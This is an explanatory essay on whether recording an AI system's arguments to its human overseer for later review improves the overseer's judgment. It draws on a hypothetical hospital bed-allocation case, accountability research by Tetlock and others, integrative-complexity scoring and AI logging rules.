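# Does recording AI persuasion for later review improve human judgment?

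## What a persuasion record is and what it is meant to do

A persuasion record is a log of the arguments an AI system made to its overseer, along with the overseer's replies and decision. The overseer is the person with authority to approve, correct or refuse what the AI does or proposes. An organisation keeps the log so that a reviewer, who may be another person or a body, can later read it and judge how the overseer handled the arguments.

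Such exchanges arise because an AI system can be under human control and still be free to disagree. In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic asks its model Claude to voice disagreement through channels its overseers would endorse, and to influence their beliefs and actions only by legitimate means, such as sharing evidence or giving well-reasoned arguments. An AI that follows these rules will sometimes try to change its overseer's mind, and the overseer then has to decide whether the argument is good. Recording the exchange might help, because people may think harder when they expect someone to review their decision, but it might also push the overseer towards whichever decision is easiest to defend.

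### A hospital example

Suppose a hospital uses an AI system to help allocate beds. When two patients are equally ill, the next bed goes to the one who registered first. One evening the AI argues to the bed manager, who oversees it, that this rule is unfair. Patients with a family doctor often register by phone before they leave home, while patients without one register on arrival, so the rule favors patients who have a doctor. The AI proposes giving the bed to whoever fell ill first instead. The manager objects that patients can misreport when their symptoms began, whereas the hospital itself records registration times. After a few more exchanges, the manager accepts or refuses the change. The hospital stores the conversation, and its ethics committee may read it.

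The AI's argument combines a factual claim about who registers early with a moral claim that having a family doctor should not help anyone get a bed. The manager can check the factual claim against admissions data, but no data will settle the moral one. The manager may also have worked under the old rule for years without asking whether it was fair.

### What the record holds and what it misses

A full record at the hospital would include the AI's arguments, the manager's replies, any reasons the manager gave, the decision, and the time of each step. The times could show, for example, that the manager approved the change forty seconds after receiving three pages of argument, which the committee would not learn from the stated reasons.

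Logging formats for software agents (AI systems that carry out tasks with tools) already cover part of this. In *Agentic process evidence*, Kainan and Hershman (2026) propose one for programming work. Its session log is a timestamped record of the instructions to the AI and the AI's written reasoning, replies and tool use. A separate signed statement ties the session to its result and names an accountable owner. The statement also has an optional field for the logins of the people who oversaw the work, but no dedicated field for why they approved it. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a paper on logging under European law, criticizes current logs more broadly for concentrating on system events such as inputs, outputs and errors. It proposes also recording interactions between person and machine, including the points where a human exercised oversight, exchanges that repaired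 a misunderstanding, and who owned the final decision.

The law requires less than that. Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to allow the automatic recording of events, starting on 2 December 2027 for one group of systems and on 2 August 2028 for another (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 12*). The article does not mention arguments or an overseer's reasons, and only certain biometric systems must record who verified a result. Identifying that person can be hard. *Engaged AI Governance* (2026) describes a company whose new logging tool tracked which customer organisation had used its AI but could not identify the individual overseer. Fixing this would have meant changing the login and logging systems, which might have weakened data privacy. With a tool like that, the ethics committee could learn that the hospital had approved the new bed rule, but not who had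 approved it.

The record also omits whatever the bed manager doesn't type in. The manager might phone a consultant before answering, remember a complaint from last winter, or be tired. The human half of the conversation is therefore likely to be less complete than the AI's half, and the manager writes it knowing that others may read it.

*From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (Janssen, 2026) gives a test for what a reader can recover from a record. A record answers a yes-or-no question of fact only if some procedure applied to its contents yields the true answer. One of Janssen's examples is whether a human was able to intervene, which depends on whether someone had the authority and enough time to do so. A bare log of actions contains neither fact. The hospital's log might record approval at 21:40 without showing the committee whether the manager had the power to suspend the rule, or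 any time to think with eleven patients waiting.

Securing the log against tampering does not close these gaps. Kainan and Hershman point out that a valid signature proves who produced the contents and that nobody has altered them since, but not that they are true or include every relevant fact. Nor does it stop anyone from deleting the file. Janssen adds that even a well-structured record can be incomplete, selective or made in bad faith.

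### Evidence afterwards, expectation beforehand

Storing the exchange helps the hospital in two ways. If the new rule goes badly, or a patient complains about the old one, the committee can see what the AI argued and what the manager replied. Storing it also influences the manager before any review, because the manager expects that the committee may read the exchange. Mark Bovens makes the same distinction for public officials in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*. He writes that holding them to account is retrospective by nature, but that many officials foresee an unfavourable judgment and adjust their policies before it comes.

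Each effect can occur without the other. A recording the manager doesn't know about is still evidence, though it doesn't change the manager's behaviour, and a recording the committee never opens can shape the manager's conduct every day if the manager thinks someone might open it. The expectation of review can also weaken the evidence, since a manager who writes with the committee in mind leaves a less faithful record of the actual reasoning. Anthropic treats influence that Claude would not be comfortable sharing as a red flag for manipulation, and a committee with the full exchange might catch such influence. But managers could still be making worse decisions because they expect the committee to review them. Whether recording improves human judgment therefore depends on how that expectation affects their decisions.

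Psychologists call this accountability, the expectation that one may have to justify one's judgment to someone else. Sedikides, Herbst and colleagues use a similar definition in *Accountability as a Deterrent to Self-Enhancement*, which describes people who expect to explain, justify and defend the grades they give their own essays. Bovens instead defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify some conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences. These can be informal, such as the embarrassment of having to answer in front of television cameras.

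The psychological definition matters most for a persuasion record, because what the manager expects affects how they think. Bovens's definition helps check whether that expectation has any basis. He argues that openness alone is not accountability, since it need not involve scrutiny by any particular forum. For example, a hospital might archive every conversation but assign nobody to read them. He also describes officials who answer to several forums at once, each with its own criteria. The bed manager may too, if an ethics committee, a regulator and a patient's lawyer could all obtain the same record.

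The reviewer judges the human who dealt with the AI, which makes the job different from other kinds of checking around an AI system. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, describes a company that screens job applicants with AI. A hiring manager decides whether the AI's evaluation of each applicant is fit to use, a technician watches the system's overall performance, and compliance officers assess whether its behaviour raises problems of fairness. The hiring manager corresponds to the bed manager, but the compliance officers judge the AI rather than the hiring manager.

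"Accountability" covers many arrangements. In *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, a chapter on intelligence analysts, Tetlock and Mellers break it down into who must answer to whom, for what, under which ground rules and with what consequences. In the hospital example, the manager answers to the ethics committee for the handling of the AI's argument. The example doesn't specify whether the committee has known views about the rule, whether it will judge the reasoning or the result, or what it does to a manager it finds at fault. Tetlock and Mellers argue that variations like these can change how people think as well as what they say they think.

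### Two ways to be wrong

An overseer can wrongly accept an unsound argument or wrongly reject a sound one. In the hospital, a wrong acceptance replaces a tolerable rule with a worse one, and some patients wait longer than they should. A wrong rejection leaves an unfair rule in place, and patients without a family doctor keep losing beds to patients who have one. Wrong rejections are harder to notice because they don't produce a new rule with a date and an author.

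Anthropic does not assume that humans' moral views are always better than the AI's, so an overseer can err by wrongly rejecting the AI's arguments as well as by wrongly accepting them. Its constitution raises the possibility that Claude's understanding of ethics might eventually exceed that of its makers, and also that flawed training has left Claude with mistaken beliefs or bad values it is unaware of. Both can be true of the same system at different times. An overseer who rejects every argument is protected against the bad values but learns nothing from the better understanding. Recognizing these two errors does not require a settled theory of ethics, only that some moral arguments are better than others, although the reviewer may be no better than the overseer at telling which.

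Tetlock and Mellers analyse the equivalent problem for intelligence analysts, who can miss a country that is building nuclear weapons or accuse one that is not. They use signal detection theory, a statistical framework that treats a person's ability to distinguish two kinds of case and their threshold for saying yes as separate quantities. Two equally able analysts can make very different errors because one fears misses and the other fears false alarms. Tetlock and Mellers argue that accountability can only change the mix of errors unless it changes how well people process information or what information they process.

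Suppose the AI makes 100 arguments to the bed manager over a year, of which 50 are sound. A common measure of how well the manager tells sound arguments from unsound ones is d′ = z(H) − z(F), where H is the share of sound arguments the manager accepts, F is the share of unsound ones the manager accepts, and z converts a share into a position on the normal curve. A higher d′ means the manager tells them apart more reliably.

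| Bed manager | Sound arguments accepted | Unsound arguments accepted (wrong acceptances) | Wrong rejections | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expects no review | 40 of 50 | 15 of 50 | 10 | 1.4 |
| Expects review, becomes stricter | 25 of 50 | 4 of 50 | 25 | 1.4 |
| Expects review, reasons better | 45 of 50 | 8 of 50 | 5 | 2.3 |

The stricter manager makes 11 fewer wrong acceptances and 15 more wrong rejections, with no gain in ability. A committee that looked only at the changes its managers had approved would count this as a success, and would even prefer this manager to the one who reasons better. The shift could still be worthwhile, since Tetlock and Mellers allow that it can be useful to bring people's thresholds into line with what the organisation wants. On these figures, the hospital benefits if a wrong acceptance does more than about 1.4 times the harm of a wrong rejection. But this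 is a change of policy, and the hospital could have made it by telling its managers to be more cautious.

### Two predictions

The hopeful prediction is that a manager who expects the committee to read the exchange will reason better. The manager will look for weak points in both the AI's argument and the case for the existing rule, check the admissions data, and make fewer errors of both kinds. The rival prediction is defensive choice, in which the manager picks the option that will be easier to justify, even while believing another is better.

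A manager who chooses defensively may refuse the AI's advice or accept it, depending on which is safer for the manager. If the committee wrote the bed rule, keeping it is safer. If hospital policy requires a written explanation whenever staff overrule the AI, agreeing with the AI is safer. The committee cannot easily tell a careful manager from a defensive one by reading the record, because both have a motive to write down plenty of reasons.

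In *The Tricky Psychology of Holding Government Accountable*, an interview by Beck, the psychologist Philip Tetlock said that having to answer to others sometimes leads people to explore a question more openly before they decide. At other times, it leads them to conform to their audience or hold more firmly to their existing views. Tetlock, whose research informs much of this debate, concluded that only quite specialised forms of accountability make people more self-critical, and that most forms do not improve judgment.

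Which prediction holds for a persuasion record depends on what the manager believes about it. The record can change the manager's behavior only if the manager remembers it exists and thinks someone with standing may read it. The manager's idea of what the committee wants to find may matter as much as the prospect that someone will read the record.

The expectation then has to change the manager's thinking, whether towards self-criticism, conformity or self-justification. *Lessons from five decades of experimental and behavioral research on accountability*, a systematic review, covers 266 experiments on this step published between 1970 and 2016. Better thinking must then affect the decision. The manager may see that the AI is right about the bed rule and still refuse the change, because a refusal is unlikely to get anyone into trouble later.

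Blame is assigned last, but it affects how staff respond to the AI's later arguments. If the committee reprimands a manager for accepting a change that went wrong, and never asks about the changes that managers turned down, the rest of the staff will expect to be blamed for accepting a bad argument from the AI but not for rejecting a good one.

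## Integrative complexity: how it is scored and what the score shows

Testing whether a bed manager reasons better when expecting review requires a way to measure reasoning. Psychologists who study accountability often score people's writing for integrative complexity, on a scale from 1 to 7 that reflects how many perspectives a text distinguishes and how far it connects them. *Assessing integrative complexity at a distance* (Suedfeld, Guttieri and Tetlock, 2003) explains that the method works on almost any connected text, including speeches and interviews. A hospital could therefore apply it to its managers' written reasons.

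### Differentiation and integration

Differentiation means recognizing more than one legitimate viewpoint or dimension of an issue. A manager who considers only fairness shows none, while one who accepts that fairness and reliable records both matter shows some. Integration means connecting those considerations, for example by weighing a trade-off between them or explaining why reasonable people disagree. It depends on differentiation because it requires at least two considerations to connect.

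A text with neither differentiation nor integration scores 1. Differentiation alone scores 3, and both together score 5. A 7 also requires a general principle that puts the connections in context and shows where they stop holding. Coders give a 2, 4 or 6 when the features of the next level are only implicit in the text.

In the three invented rationales below, the bed manager approves the AI's proposal to give the next bed to whoever fell ill first.

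| Score | The manager's rationale | Reason for the score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "The registration rule is unfair. Having a family doctor should never get anyone a bed sooner. I'm changing it." | Fairness is the only consideration. |
| 3 | "The registration rule favors patients with a family doctor. But we record registration times ourselves, and patients can be wrong about when they fell ill. I'm approving the change." | Fairness and reliability both count, but the manager doesn't relate them. |
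| 5 | "Using the onset of illness is fairer but less reliable, so we'd be giving up some accuracy for fairness. When patients fell ill days apart, an error of a few hours won't change who goes first. The trade is worth it, and I'm approving the change." | The manager states the trade-off and explains when it matters. |

The manager might score a 7 by explaining how every admission rule involves a tradeoff between fairness and what the hospital can verify, and why the right balance differs between emergencies and planned operations.

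Coders score the structure of the reasons, not the position, so the manager could have refused the change at any of these levels. They also don't check whether the reasons are true. If admissions data showed that patients without a family doctor register as early as everyone else, the rationale that scored 5 would rest on a false claim but still score 5.

### Human coders

Coders have traditionally learned the system in workshops lasting several days, where they discuss difficult passages. To qualify, they must produce scores that correlate at .85 or higher with an expert's, which Suedfeld and colleagues say is hard to achieve without repeated practice and feedback. Two trained coders reached .87 in an experiment reported in *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability* (Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger, 1989). One did not know the hypotheses or which condition each text came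 from, and the researchers used that coder's score whenever the two disagreed.

That is good agreement across a large set of texts, but a single passage is a weak guide to the person who wrote it. In *Flattering and Unflattering Personality Portraits of Integratively Simple and Complex Managers*, Tetlock, Peterson and Berry (1993) had 131 business students each write six short stories about pictures. Scores for different pictures correlated at only .18 to .40. Researchers usually average at least five paragraphs from each person on each occasion, whereas the bed manager may write only one.

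High scores are also rare. The business students averaged 2.2, and none averaged above 4.0. No text in the 1989 experiment scored 7. People tend to score lower when they have little time or speak without preparation, so a manager with eleven patients waiting would probably score lower than the same manager writing the next morning. Coders cannot score a text that only describes events, so some entries would get no score.

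### Automated scoring

Trained coders could not keep up with a hospital that logs thousands of decisions. But Baker-Brown and colleagues, who wrote the scoring manual, warned that counting words would not be enough to score a text. For instance, "on the other hand" often signals differentiation, but writers can use it without differentiating, or differentiate in other words.

*Automated Integrative Complexity* (Conway, Conway and colleagues, 2014) describes AutoIC, a scorer built from words and phrases that tend to appear in complex texts. Its scores correlated with those of human experts at .82 for whole documents but only .46 for single paragraphs, so it is more useful for comparing large archives than for judging one manager's rationale. *The Language of Dialogue Is Complex* (2019) describes a machine-learning scorer that also uses sentence structure. On the official scoring test, its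 F1 score, which penalizes both missed and mistaken classifications, was almost 25% higher than that of earlier methods.

Researchers have tested how well language models score several qualities close to integrative complexity. Stavropoulos, Crone and Grossmann (2024) had models including GPT-4 classify 347 adults' accounts of a workplace conflict for qualities such as perspective-taking and the search for compromise. The models agreed with expert coders more than 80% of the time. *LLM Raters of Writing and Reasoning* reports how closely GPT-4o matched human scorers on school students' evaluations of scientific evidence. With a scoring guide, worked examples and human oversight, agreement was about .73 to .75 on the kappa scale, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. It fell to −.05 when the researchers removed the context from the prompts and the human oversight.

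For *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, Karvetski, Huang and colleagues (2026) paid only about $400 to have GPT-4o score 55,463 explanations of forecasts for 60 reasoning patterns, including dialectical reasoning and confirmation bias. When they repeated the scoring with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, the two models' agreement, corrected for chance, was .59 (kappa).

A model that ranks texts as human coders do may still score them all too high or too low. *Large Language Models Are Democracy Coders with Attitudes* (2025) found this in ratings of how democratic countries are. On average, GPT-4o scored countries 0.28 lower than the experts did, and Llama-3.1 scored them 0.5 higher. If a hospital flagged every rationale below 3, the number of managers it flagged could depend on which model it used. Models may also be least dependable on difficult texts. In *Observational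 Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), 13 models disagreed with one another most on the texts that divided human coders. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so newer models may do better than these figures.

### Whether a higher score means better judgment

Suedfeld and colleagues argue that the score is unrelated to whether a decision is moral or correct, although many psychologists have treated complex thinking as simply better. One of their examples is the American debate over slavery before the Civil War. Tetlock, Armor and Peterson (1994) found that moderates who opposed slavery but wanted to preserve the Union scored higher than both radical abolitionists and slavery's supporters. The moderates were Free-Soil Republicans, who opposed the spread of slavery, and Democrats aligned with President James Buchanan. They sought compromises that would avoid war and leave slavery in place in many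 states.

The abolitionists demanded an end to slavery even if it meant civil war or the breakup of the Union. They were right about slavery, yet both they and slavery's defenders scored lower on integrative complexity than the moderates. The moderates' complexity had some value, since they correctly predicted how much bloodshed abolition might cause. But seeing the harms on both sides did not lead them to the right moral conclusion.

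Tetlock attributes such patterns to value conflict. People reason in more complex ways when they care about two conflicting values to a similar degree, as the moderates did about ending slavery and keeping the Union. Someone who puts one value far above the other has little to trade off. A bed manager's score of 1 could therefore come from carelessness or from a firm conviction that may well be correct. Suppose the AI proposed giving beds first to patients who could pay. A manager who replied "No, we treat people by need" would score 1 and avoid wrongly accepting the proposal. A committee that rewarded high scores would encourage managers to find merit in such proposals.

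Forecasting offers a more direct test, because researchers can later check who was right. Karvetski and colleagues included three AutoIC complexity scores among more than 100 older text measures. These measures' correlations with accuracy were at most .03 for individual forecasts and .28 for a forecaster's whole season. A score combining reasoning patterns that GPT-4o identified had higher correlations, .19 and .51, though it was better at identifying weak forecasters than the best ones.

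Human readers were worse than the model at judging the same set of forecasts. Their ratings of the explanations correlated with the accuracy of individual forecasts at .07, compared with .23 for the model's combined score. They also favored longer explanations, although length was essentially unrelated to accuracy. An ethics committee may make the same mistake and give credit to managers who write more. For the moral part of the bed decision, the committee would have no later outcome to check its judgment against.

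The study of business students suggests that the score also partly reflects personality. Assessors who did not know the scores observed 94 of the students over a weekend. Those judging managerial skill gave complex writers higher marks for initiative (r = .22) and for being objective about themselves (r = .21). The personality assessors, however, rated complex writers as more hostile and less dependable, and described them in ways that fitted a profile of narcissism (r = .27). Students who wrote simpler stories seemed to them warmer and more reliable, but also more suggestible. Scores were not significantly related to results on a management aptitude test.

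These correlations are modest, and the researchers tested many of them. On one personality checklist, 18 of 100 items reached significance, when chance alone would produce about five. Neither type is obviously the better overseer either, because a suggestible manager might give in to a bad argument from the AI and a contrary one might resist a good one.

### Thinking or self-presentation

Using the score to study reasoning assumes that people write roughly as they think. The rival view is that they write to make an impression. A manager might list objections to look careful, or leave them out to look firm.

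Several findings support the view that the score reflects thinking. Tetlock (1984), in *Cognitive Style and Political Belief Systems in the British House of Commons*, scored confidential interviews with 89 members of Parliament. Moderate socialists scored higher than moderate conservatives, who scored higher than extreme socialists and extreme conservatives. American politicians showed a similar peak just left of center. Because the British interviews were confidential, their result is hard to attribute to a desire to impress the public, although the MPs may still have wanted to impress the interviewer.

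Stress can also lower complexity when people have little reason to manage how they sound. Suedfeld and colleagues describe an experiment in which noise made students' writing less complex. They also cite evidence that novelists and scientists wrote more simply during periods of acute social stress, even on unrelated topics. Leaders planning surprise attacks became less complex beforehand, although appearing open-minded would have helped hide their plans. The business students also had little reason to make a story about a picture sound complex, yet their scores matched parts of how they described themselves and how others saw them.

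The case for self-presentation rests partly on comparisons of public and private texts, which should differ in complexity if people adjust it for an audience. Two studies found such a difference and three did not. Complexity also varies with political role. Canadian politicians in the governing party gave more complex speeches than those in opposition, and people attacking an established policy generally speak more simply than those defending it. These differences could be strategic, but holding power may also expose people to more information and more conflicting demands.

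Private texts cannot show whether the score reflects thinking or self-presentation, because a politician may write even a diary with future readers in mind. Suedfeld and colleagues point out that if every private text counts as a performance, no evidence could refute the self-presentation theory. They conclude that the score reflects both thinking and social influence. In the 1989 experiment, expecting to justify their opinions changed the complexity of participants' supposedly confidential notes. This could reflect a change in their thinking, or they may have been rehearsing for the conversation ahead.

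For some purposes, it does not matter whether the score reflects thinking or self-presentation. A drop in a leader's complexity may help to predict war whether the leader has stopped seeing alternatives or is only trying to look resolute. The ethics committee, however, wants to know how the manager handled the AI's argument. A rationale that scores 5 is evidence that the manager weighed fairness against reliability only to the extent that the score reflects thinking, and not just the manager's knowledge of what a balanced answer looks like.

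This is especially hard to judge from a persuasion record, because the committee has no private version to compare with the recorded one. The manager may not even have written the rationale. Researchers who score politicians' speeches have long worried about ghostwriters, and a manager could ask an AI system to draft a balanced set of reasons. The time stamps would sometimes reveal this by showing that a polished rationale appeared almost immediately after a long argument.

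## How expecting a review changes thinking

Philip Tetlock proposed the social contingency model in a 1985 chapter to explain why expecting a review can make people more open-minded in one situation and less so in another. The model assumes that people want the approval and respect of those they answer to, and that they prefer not to think harder than they have to. Psych Safety's *Accountability*, a summary of the chapter, describes the model's decision-maker as a kind of politician. In the model, how people respond to an expected review depends on whether they know the audience's views and whether they have already committed themselves to a position.

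### The social contingency model

Suppose the bed manager has not yet replied to the AI's proposal and knows that the ethics committee likes the registration rule. Agreeing with the committee takes little effort and carries little risk, so the model predicts that the manager will conform. Tetlock calls this shortcut the acceptability heuristic, because the manager looks for an acceptable answer instead of weighing the arguments.

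A manager who doesn't know what the committee thinks can't use that shortcut. Objections could come from any side, so the manager has to anticipate them. The model therefore predicts preemptive self-criticism, which should make the manager's reasoning more complex. Tetlock and Boettger (1989), in *Accountability*, add that people need to learn about the review before they see the evidence. A manager who knows that the hospital logs every exchange meets that condition.

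Both predictions change once the manager has taken a position, for example by telling the AI that the registration rule is fair. Because switching sides would then look like a lack of conviction, the model predicts defensive bolstering, in which the manager puts most of their effort into justifying the position, whatever the committee thinks.

People can also combine these responses. A manager who doesn't know the committee's views might guess them, lean towards the guess and still look for objections, arriving at a complex answer somewhere in the middle. A manager who does know the committee's views might sincerely come to share them.

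### The 1983 experiment

Much of the early evidence for the model came from an experiment that Tetlock published in 1983. *Sociopolitical Orientation and Self-Presentation in the Measurement of Moral Judgment* (Kunka, 1985) describes it in detail. Participants gave their opinions on three controversial social issues. One group expected no discussion afterwards. The other three groups expected another participant to see their answers, which they would have to justify in a face-to-face discussion. Tetlock told one of these groups that the partner was liberal, another that the partner was conservative, and the third nothing about the partner's views. Before giving their opinions, participants wrote down their thoughts on each issue, and Tetlock assured them that the partner would not see these notes.

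Participants who expected a liberal partner gave more liberal opinions than those who expected no discussion, and those who expected a conservative partner gave more conservative ones. Neither group's notes became more complex. Participants who knew nothing about their partner wrote more complex notes than any other group, and their opinions did not shift significantly. Tetlock had expected them to move to the middle of the scale, but they moved slightly in the liberal direction, which he interpreted as a guess about the partner's likely views.

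Participants moved further towards their partner's view in the opinions they expected to defend than in their private notes, so some of the conformity was a change in what they were willing to say. *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* reports a similar gap between public and private answers when a human majority pressured people making moral decisions.

In that 2026 experiment, people conformed to an AI's recommendation about as often when it came with reasons as when it didn't. Tetlock told Beck that some people make "elastic-band shifts", in which they adopt their audience's view and return to their own when the audience leaves. If a manager did this, a committee reading the manager's answers would mostly learn what the manager thought the committee believed.

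### The 1989 experiment

Six years later, Tetlock and colleagues kept the four audience conditions and added a test of commitment. They randomly assigned 325 participants to eight groups and asked them about four policies: affirmative action quotas, tuition fees at the University of California, a freeze on nuclear weapons, and the death penalty. Participants who were not accountable read that their answers were anonymous and that researchers at another institution would analyse them. The rest expected to explain and justify their opinions to another participant in a taped conversation. As before, some expected to talk to a liberal, some to a conservative, and some to a person whose views they did not know.

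On each issue, participants listed their thoughts and rated the policy on three scales, such as unfair to fair. Four groups listed their thoughts before rating the policy, and the other four rated it first. The ratings served as the commitment, since the partner would see them and the conversation would focus on them. Accountable participants also signed their names. The thought lists were supposed to stay confidential. All accountable participants knew about the conversation from the start, so the groups differed only in whether they listed their thoughts before or after taking a stand.

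The table shows the average complexity of the thoughts, on the 1 to 7 scale, and the average attitude, where 7 is the most liberal.

| Expected audience | Complexity, thoughts first | Complexity, ratings first | Attitude, thoughts first | Attitude, ratings first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.56 | 1.64 | 4.80 | 4.64 |
| Unknown views | 2.05 | 1.39 | 4.68 | 4.50 |
| Liberal | 1.66 | 1.32 | 5.49 | 4.71 |
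| Conservative | 1.76 | 1.47 | 4.37 | 4.67 |

Among participants who wrote their thoughts first, those who didn't know their audience's views scored significantly higher than every other group. The difference was significant on three of the four issues, and tuition fees showed a weaker trend in the same direction. Participants who knew their audience's views instead shifted their attitudes towards them, by 0.69 points for a liberal audience and 0.43 for a conservative one.

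Among participants who gave their ratings first, accountability had the opposite effect on complexity, with all three accountable groups writing simpler thoughts than the unaccountable group. For participants who expected an unknown audience, rating first lowered average complexity from 2.05 to 1.39. Thoughts also matched attitudes more closely when participants rated first. The number of liberal thoughts correlated with liberal attitudes at .74, compared with .60 when participants wrote first, as one would expect if those who rated first were collecting reasons for a position they had already taken.

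Even the best group averaged only about 2, the score coders give when a text only implies a second perspective. A typical text from that group was less complex than the bed manager's invented rationale that scored 3. Expecting a stranger's questions did not make most participants think in a balanced way, but it clearly changed what they wrote. The published test statistic implies a difference of nearly 0.9 standard deviations between the unknown audience and no audience, which is a large gain compared with how much participants differed from one another.

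### Results that went against the model

Taking a stand narrowed people's thinking only when they also expected to defend it. Participants who answered to nobody scored about the same whether they wrote first (1.56) or rated first (1.64). The model had predicted instead that taking a stand would simplify thinking even without an audience, because people like to justify their choices to themselves. A bed manager could perhaps form a first opinion in private and stay open to the AI's next argument, but become much less open after putting the same opinion on the record.

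Conformity also took more thought than the model predicted. Participants who gave their ratings straight away, without time to write first, hardly shifted towards their partner, though they should have if conformity were an automatic shortcut. When the researchers adjusted statistically for the liberal and conservative thoughts that participants had listed, the shifts shrank but did not disappear. Tetlock and colleagues concluded that participants had tried to understand their partner's outlook and had worked some of it into their own.

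When a manager has reasoned towards the committee's view, conformity is harder for a reviewer to recognize because the manager can give sincere reasons for that view. More time to think may not protect the manager from this kind of conformity. But taking a well-informed committee's view seriously could lead to a better decision.

The students' politics also affected the results. Participants listed 2.7 times as many liberal thoughts as conservative ones, and the conservative thoughts often qualified a liberal argument, which raised the complexity score. When participants expected a liberal partner, those with more conservative positions wrote more complex thoughts than the liberals did. Liberals who expected a conservative partner showed no such increase. The researchers attributed this to the study's liberal setting, not to a difference in how liberals and conservatives think. In a hospital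 where most staff support the registration rule, a manager who sides with the AI might examine the question more carefully than one who defends the rule.

Personality explained little. Dogmatic participants wrote somewhat simpler thoughts overall, but accountability affected them no differently than it affected others. Socially anxious participants were more self-critical before an unknown audience, and more defensive once they had committed themselves to a position and expected a conservative audience. Accountable participants in general felt more nervous and uncomfortable than the others but also said they liked the experiment more.

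### How a log differs from a live conversation

A persuasion record resembles this experiment in that the bed manager knows about the recording in advance and the hospital may be able to link it to the manager's name. But the participants expected to meet their questioner during the same session, whereas a committee might read the manager's exchange months later, or never, and might not ask any questions.

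Tetlock and colleagues write that they needed to mention the tape recorder to make accountability credible. The tape alone cannot explain their results, because every accountable group expected it and the groups still responded very differently. But no group expected a recording without a conversation, the closest match to a log, so the experiment can't show how much of the effect would remain without the partner.

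The conversation may matter. Tetlock and colleagues distinguish expecting to justify one's views from expecting only to pass them on to someone who knows nothing about the subject. In earlier research, expecting to justify a judgment made people less likely to explain others' behaviour by their character and overlook their circumstances, while expecting to pass on information made them more likely to do so. A manager who expects hard questions from the committee expects to justify a judgment, while one who fills in a "reasons" box for an unknown reader may be closer to just passing on information.

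The 1989 experiment measured complexity in confidential thought lists, whereas the committee reads the reasons the manager writes in the log. A rise in the complexity of those reasons would therefore be weaker evidence of better thinking than a rise in the confidential lists was.

An ethics committee may also be able to reprimand the manager, whereas the participants faced a fellow participant whom they might never meet again. The manager therefore probably wants approval more. A manager who knows what the committee wants is likely to conform more rather than become more self-critical.

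None of this will happen unless the manager believes the review will take place. Kunka used Tetlock's method in a later experiment and found that some participants were surprised when the promised discussion actually happened. When asked to rate how much they had believed in it from 1 to 10, participants most often answered 7. A few had recently been deceived in another experiment. Kunka thought such doubts might have weakened the effect. Staff who have never heard of the committee opening a log have more reason than these participants to doubt that a review will happen.

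### Later tests

According to Tetlock and Boettger, a 1987 study by Tetlock and Kim again found that accountability led to more complex thought, in this case when people predicted others' answers to a personality test. But Ploger (2018), in *The Effect of Accountability on Dialectical and Elaborative Complexity*, failed to replicate the effect of an audience whose views are unknown. Ploger asked 185 undergraduates for their views on abortion, immigration, climate change and gun ownership. In half the conditions, participants were promised anonymity. In the other half, they were told that they would have to explain their views to someone whose opinions they didn't know.

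Participants who expected to explain themselves did not write significantly more complex answers (p = .324). With that many participants, the study would very likely have detected an effect as large as the one found in 1989.

The null result is not conclusive. Participants who expected to justify their views dropped out more often (p = .007), so those who remained in the two groups may have differed from the start. The study was also an undergraduate thesis, and it is one null result against several positive ones. Tetlock and colleagues cite other investigators who found similar benefits from accountability, and researchers still rely on the original experiments. *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* (2026), for example, cites the 1983 and 1989 experiments as evidence that expecting others' evaluation can change how people reason. The unknown-audience effect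 is plausible, but a hospital shouldn't assume it will occur.

The dropouts matter in themselves because people can also withdraw from review at work. A bed manager can't quit as a participant in an experiment can, but can settle the question over the phone or type one bland sentence.

Kunka's experiment is closer to the hospital case because it used moral dilemmas and an audience with some authority. Kunka sorted 135 students into conservatives, moderates and liberals. Some expected to justify their answers to a university instructor, whom Kunka described as either liberal or conservative. Kunka did not include an audience whose views were unknown. The students then took positions on issues that the dilemmas raised, and Kunka scored those positions for conservatism from 0 to 28.

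Conservatives and liberals both moved towards the middle, whichever instructor they expected. Conservatives averaged 18.9 with no audience, 16.1 for a conservative instructor and 12.5 for a liberal one. Liberals averaged 8.5 with no audience, 12.1 for a conservative instructor and 11.1 for a liberal one. Conformity alone would not explain why conservatives became less conservative for a conservative instructor. Only the conservatives' shift for a liberal instructor was significant by itself, but the difference between conservatives, moderates and liberals was clear when nobody was accountable and not significant with either audience. Accountability had no significant effect on complexity, which fits the model, since these students all knew the instructor's views.

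This kind of moderation could lead the bed manager to a compromise, such as using the AI's rule only at weekends. The compromise would be easy to defend to almost anyone, but if the AI's argument is sound, the unfair registration rule still applies on weekdays, and if the argument is unsound, some patients wait longer for no good reason.

*Do the Right Thing* (Brown, 1999) tested accountability on people doing something close to their normal work. Staff from several advertising agencies took part in a simulated meeting about 12 advertisements. They first judged each advertisement privately, then received research data and predicted how much consumers would like it. Brown varied whether participants expected to be accountable for their predictions and how informative the research was.

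Accountability had opposite effects on two groups of colleagues. Research and account staff, whose supervisors tend to favor numbers, gave the research more weight when they were accountable. Creative staff, whose supervisors tend to favor empathy and personal judgment, gave it less. Each group leaned towards the way of deciding that the people it answered to would respect, which Brown calls policy bolstering. Brown warns that this can make agreement harder in a mixed group.

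Brown found that accountable participants relied more on their own judgment when the research was uninformative, which suggests that they had paid attention to its quality. But accountability also made them more confident in their predictions, regardless of their accuracy. A confident rationale in the hospital's log might therefore reflect the manager's expectation of a review more than the strength of the manager's case.

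Brown's study extends the idea of conformity from conclusions to methods. The ethics committee could influence the manager even if it has no opinion on the AI's bed rule. A manager who expects a committee of mostly lawyers might prefer registration times because the hospital can prove them, while one who expects mostly doctors might give more weight to a clinical estimate of when each patient fell ill. Either manager could be neglecting the better evidence for the case at hand.

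### The bed manager's likely response

Tetlock told Beck that accountability makes people more self-critical when they respect the audience, don't know its views, and feel no pressure to justify what they have already said or done. A hospital that records AI persuasion for review will often fail to meet these conditions.

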